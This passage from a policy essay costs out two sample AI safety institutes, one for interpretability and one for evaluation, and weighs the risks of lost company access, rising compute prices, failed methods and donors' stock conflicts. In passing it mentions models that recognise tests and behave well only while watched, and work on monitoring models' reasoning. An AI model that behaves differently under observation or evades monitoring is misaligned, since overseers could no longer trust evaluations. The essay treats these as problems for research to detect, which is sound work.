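An institute may show signs from both columns. For example, one with eight-year programmes run by people on one-year contracts will be slow to drop an outdated subject and will soon lose the staff who could have moved to a better one. Such an institute should shorten the programmes and lengthen the contracts.

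## Two sample plans at the size of Janelia

Janelia spends $130 million a year. An interpretability institute and an evaluation institute would need to spend the same amount quite differently. The figures in the two plans are illustrative, and show roughly what the money could buy and how well each institute would survive a setback.

### What existing AI safety bodies spend

In 2024, the latest year covered by ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, METR spent $8.2 million, about half of it on pay. It has grown since, and its website now lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff.

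The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is much larger, with a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to AISI. That budget is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and some of it pays for grants and policy staff. The government promised AISI another £120 million in October, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If AISI spent the new money evenly over three years on top of its present budget, it would have about $142 million a year, slightly more than Janelia.

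In October 2026, Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gave Epoch AI $22.7 million for general support. Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists a $600,000 grant for compute, which would rent fewer than 30 GPUs for a year. At the small end, *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes an institute of about 14 scholars on $12 million a year. They would study how companies and governments behave, so they would not need access to private models.

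Wallsten's institute would cost about $860,000 per scholar, and AISI spends at most $890,000 per member of its technical staff. The sample plans come to about $870,000 and $930,000 per researcher or engineer, so these figures are at least plausible. Neither institute works mainly on interpretability, so the interpretability plan depends more on guesswork.

### The assumptions

Both plans use the same prices:

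- A researcher or engineer costs $400,000 a year, including taxes and benefits. METR itself paid nobody more than about $244,000 in 2024, but most senior researchers at AI companies earn $500,000 to $1 million, according to an essay from the blog The Counterfactual.
- Everyone else costs $250,000.
- A GPU rents for $2.50 an hour, or $21,900 a year.
- Each researcher and engineer uses $60,000 worth of AI agents a year, a tenth of the level at OpenAI.
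- Rented offices cost $20,000 per person, and neither institute has its own machine room.
- The director keeps a tenth of the budget in reserve.

### The interpretability institute

| Item | What it pays for | Cost per year (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 people, in 20 groups of five | $40 million |
| Engineers | 50 people, for project teams and shared software | $20 million |
| Compute | About 1,460 GPUs, rented all year | $32 million |
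| Model use | AI agents for 150 researchers and engineers | $9 million |
| Security and legal staff | 8 people | $2 million |
| Managers and support staff | 40 people | $10 million |
| Building | Offices for 198 people | $4 million |
| Reserve | Unplanned work | $13 million |
| Total | | $130 million |

Janelia employs about 600 people on this budget, three times as many as the institute would. The institute would still work much as Janelia does, with small groups, project teams and shared facilities.

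The plan puts one team of six inside a company to check whether methods developed on open-weight models also work on a closed one. The other 144 researchers and engineers can discuss all their work over lunch and publish it without a company's permission.

The speed at which models change restricts this institute more than any other difference from biology. A finding about one model is only a first guess about its successor, so groups have to keep checking old results. If that took a fifth of the researchers' time, it would cost $8 million a year in salaries. Janelia has no comparable expense. The institute can pay for this work out of its own budget, though, and doesn't need anyone's consent.

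### The evaluation institute

| Item | What it pays for | Cost per year (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 70 people | $28 million |
| Engineers | 70 people, to build tests and the software that runs them | $28 million |
| Compute | About 320 GPUs, mainly for testing open-weight models | $7 million |
| Model use | $8.4 million for staff agents and $15.6 million for test runs | $24 million |
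| Human comparisons | 100,000 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour | $10 million |
| Security and legal staff | 24 people | $6 million |
| Managers and support staff | 40 people | $10 million |
| Building | Offices for 204 people, including a small closed area | $4 million |
| Reserve | Unplanned work | $13 million |
| Total | | $130 million |

At $1,000 a run, the testing budget pays for 15,600 long runs, enough to measure about 160 success rates to within 10 percentage points. The money for human comparisons covers 2,500 attempts at 40-hour tasks or about 390 attempts at 256-hour tasks.

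Company control over models limits this plan far more than money does. If each of the five frontier companies accepted a team of six, the teams would include 30 of the 140 researchers and engineers. Doubling the budget would not create a sixth placement or extend an existing one. Most of the staff would have to build tests, examine released and open-weight models, or work for government bodies.

The evaluation institute can keep Janelia's permanent project teams, shared engineers and long appointments, but it has to give up more of Janelia's other features. The 30 people in company teams can't talk freely to their colleagues, and the companies influence what the teams study and which facts they publish. These teams also do the work a donor is most likely to want, examining models that nobody outside the companies can use.

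### If a company withdraws access

Suppose a company ends its placement and stops offering models before release, but still sells them to the public. If that company hosts the interpretability institute's team, the institute loses the work of six people. Those six can return to open-weight models, which have become better substitutes. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models' lag behind closed models in cybersecurity had shrunk from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

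After a year, the interpretability institute would have nearly everything it had planned to produce, but it would not know whether its methods worked on that company's newest models. It could offer the methods to another company, or publish the code and hope the first company's staff tried it.

The evaluation institute also loses placements for only six people, but the evidence is much harder to replace. In its report on four companies, METR judged that monitoring models' reasoning was likely to work. It relied partly on information about the models' architecture, and reported that each company's most capable model could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. It also relied on statements that the companies had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. Outsiders can't establish either point by buying access to a released model.

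A year later, the institute could still report how long a task the company's public models can finish and how easily their safeguards fail. Its knowledge of the company's monitoring would be a year old, and it would have no early warning about the next model. The other four placements would continue unless those companies followed the first company's example.

If all five withdrew, the institute could lend people to a government body that has its own access. The British science ministry, DSIT, reports that AISI has agreements with the major frontier developers and has tested more than 30 models. The institute's staff would then be working on the government's questions, and it would be hard to justify spending $130 million a year on what remained of the institute.

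### If compute costs double

A shortage of chips would probably raise both GPU rents and the price of using models. The interpretability institute spends $41 million on the two together. If both prices doubled, it would need $82 million to maintain its usage. Without drawing on its reserve, it could maintain half of that usage, or about two thirds if it spent the whole reserve.

Half would still be 730 GPUs, more than three times as many as it takes to retrain an open-weight model the size of Amazon Ergo. The institute could run one such experiment at a time, keep shared copies of a few large models and move other work to smaller ones. After a year it would have done fewer large experiments and its results on the biggest models would be less certain, but few groups would have had to stop altogether.

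The evaluation institute spends $31 million on compute and model use. Its reserve would let it keep about 70% of its usage, but it has less freedom to economise, because testing a small model doesn't show what a large one can do. If it halved the number of runs behind each success rate, the margin of error would grow from 10 percentage points to 14. It could instead keep the 10-point margin and measure 80 rates instead of the planned 160.

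The second option is usually better. A company can easily dismiss a vague result about a dangerous ability, while the institute can openly explain that it chose to test fewer things. After a year, the institute would still produce reliable warnings about the abilities it considered most dangerous, but its coverage of other abilities would have obvious gaps.

### If the main method stops working

The institute should avoid putting ten of its 20 interpretability groups on one method, because those groups' salaries cost $20 million a year and a fair comparison could show that a linear probe does the same job better. Something close to this happened with sparse autoencoders.

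The loss would be bearable because the researchers could move to other methods, and the engineers' software and the models deliberately trained to misbehave would still be useful for testing those methods. A year later the institute would probably have several new methods at an early stage and no proven replacement. Janelia's tool-builders face much the same risk, since a sensor they are developing can fail.

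For evaluators, the worst case is that models recognise nearly every test and behave well only while someone is checking. METR already relies less on such tests. In the same report, it gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave or to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, and drew instead on real incidents, the incentives that training creates, and the companies' own attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

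Much of that evidence comes from the companies, so an evaluation institute whose tests stopped working would need access more, and a company that then withdrew it would do far more damage. After a year without reliable tests of behaviour, the institute could still measure many abilities, try to defeat monitoring systems and investigate incidents. But it could say little about whether a model would misbehave in real use unless the company shared records of that use.

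### If the donor's wealth is stock in a company under review

A donor's shares could also lead readers to doubt the institute's results, even if it did all its planned work. In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Under Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board can add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. Separately, the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, which puts Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion.

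At that price, 5% of the company is worth $75 billion. Supporting one of the sample institutes from an endowment that pays out 4% a year would take $3.25 billion, a little over 4% of the Fund. Anthropic might not want to spend the money this way, since it says it keeps its safety and interpretability research inside the company. But it also mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits as a possible use of the Fund.

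If the evaluation institute held its entire $3.25 billion in Anthropic shares and published a report that cut the share price by 10%, it would lose $325 million, or two and a half years of its budget. Everyone at the institute would know this, so they would feel pressure to soften the report even if nobody at Anthropic asked them to.

The hope of further gifts adds to the pressure. If Anthropic's value rose by half from the baseline and the board added the extra 2%, the Fund's holding would be worth 2.1 times as much. A charity that expected a share would have a strong interest in the company's success even if it held no stock. The Fund is also a company that Anthropic wholly owns. It chose that form so that it could switch between kinds of giving, but an evaluator would want a donor that could not change how it gives.

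The OpenAI Foundation poses a similar problem. According to an essay in The Counterfactual, it holds $180 billion in equity, and nobody can rely on AI companies' own foundations to make AI go well.

An independent board would help with some of this. If the donor can't appoint or remove board members, and the members own no AI shares, they can protect a director who publishes something unwelcome. But the board still has to pay the staff, and if funding comes one year at a time, its members will know that a harsh report could end the funding.

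A diversified endowment deals with that directly. The donor would give the shares irrevocably, and the institute would sell them as soon as it could. The sale should be manageable, since $3.25 billion is about 0.2% of Anthropic's value. If Anthropic shares then made up 1% of a broad portfolio, a 10% fall in their price would cost the institute $3.25 million, about nine days' spending. Wallsten also wants an irrevocable endowment, to separate the funder from the research.

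Even a broad portfolio will usually contain some AI companies, and an evaluator should exclude the ones it examines. Epoch AI chooses to put part of its money into chip and AI stocks, reasoning that any gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. That makes sense for a group that mainly tracks AI progress, but an institute that did the same while judging whether particular companies are safe would have a financial stake in them.

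An evaluator needs to refuse company payment, but that doesn't solve this problem. An institute could truthfully say that it takes no fees from AI companies while getting all its money from a founder's shares. METR's stricter rule, which also covers donations from the companies' employees, would prohibit money from the Fund, or from the founders while they work at Anthropic.

Research bodies that don't judge companies can reasonably be less strict. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for making AI systems safe and controllable, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab could struggle if the credits stopped, but it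 doesn't have to tell the public whether its sponsors' models are safe.

The interpretability institute could therefore accept the shares if it sold them and published its methods openly, since other researchers could check the results on open-weight models. It should still disclose the gift whenever it reports on Anthropic's own models. The evaluation institute should accept the shares only as an irrevocable endowment, and leave reviews of Anthropic to others for at least the first few years. Even then, Anthropic's rivals might object to an examiner funded by a competitor's shareholders. A donor who wants the evaluation institute to examine Anthropic should find a different source of funding.

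### Whether the field can absorb the money

The Counterfactual argues that AI safety can't usefully put billions of dollars into research, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. It proposes spending much of the money on media campaigns and lobbying first, since people in those industries already know how to use large sums. It also points to a shortage of grantmakers, estimating that the whole field has 30 to 60, and reports that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave out $140 million in a year with three investigators.

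A single institute would cost much less than the billions the essay discusses. If the field has 3,000 people, the interpretability plan's 150 researchers and engineers would be 5% of it, and the two institutes together would employ about 10%. A campus also needs fewer grantmakers, because one large funding decision covers 20 groups and the director, who sees the work every day, divides the money among them.

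The objection is stronger about hiring. Barnes writes that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on how they train their models. An institute that paid $400,000 might find it easier to recruit from METR than from OpenAI, and it would then have spent a lot of money to move evaluators from one nonprofit to another.

Paying enough to attract people from the companies would shrink the institute. At $750,000 each, the interpretability plan's $60 million for researchers and engineers would pay for 80 people instead of 150. That may be a better use of the money if the 80 know how frontier companies build models and would otherwise be making those models more capable. METR's recent hiring is also encouraging. It reported strong interest from candidates in June 2026, and had hired from leading PhD programmes and turned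 some contractors into permanent staff.

The sensible response is to grow slowly. An institute that started with 40 researchers and engineers and grew by half each year would have 135 after three years. The founder could put the unspent money into the endowment. Expansion should stop if most new recruits come from other safety groups or if experienced staff spend more time supervising than doing research. The evaluation institute should also wait for signed access agreements before hiring its company teams.
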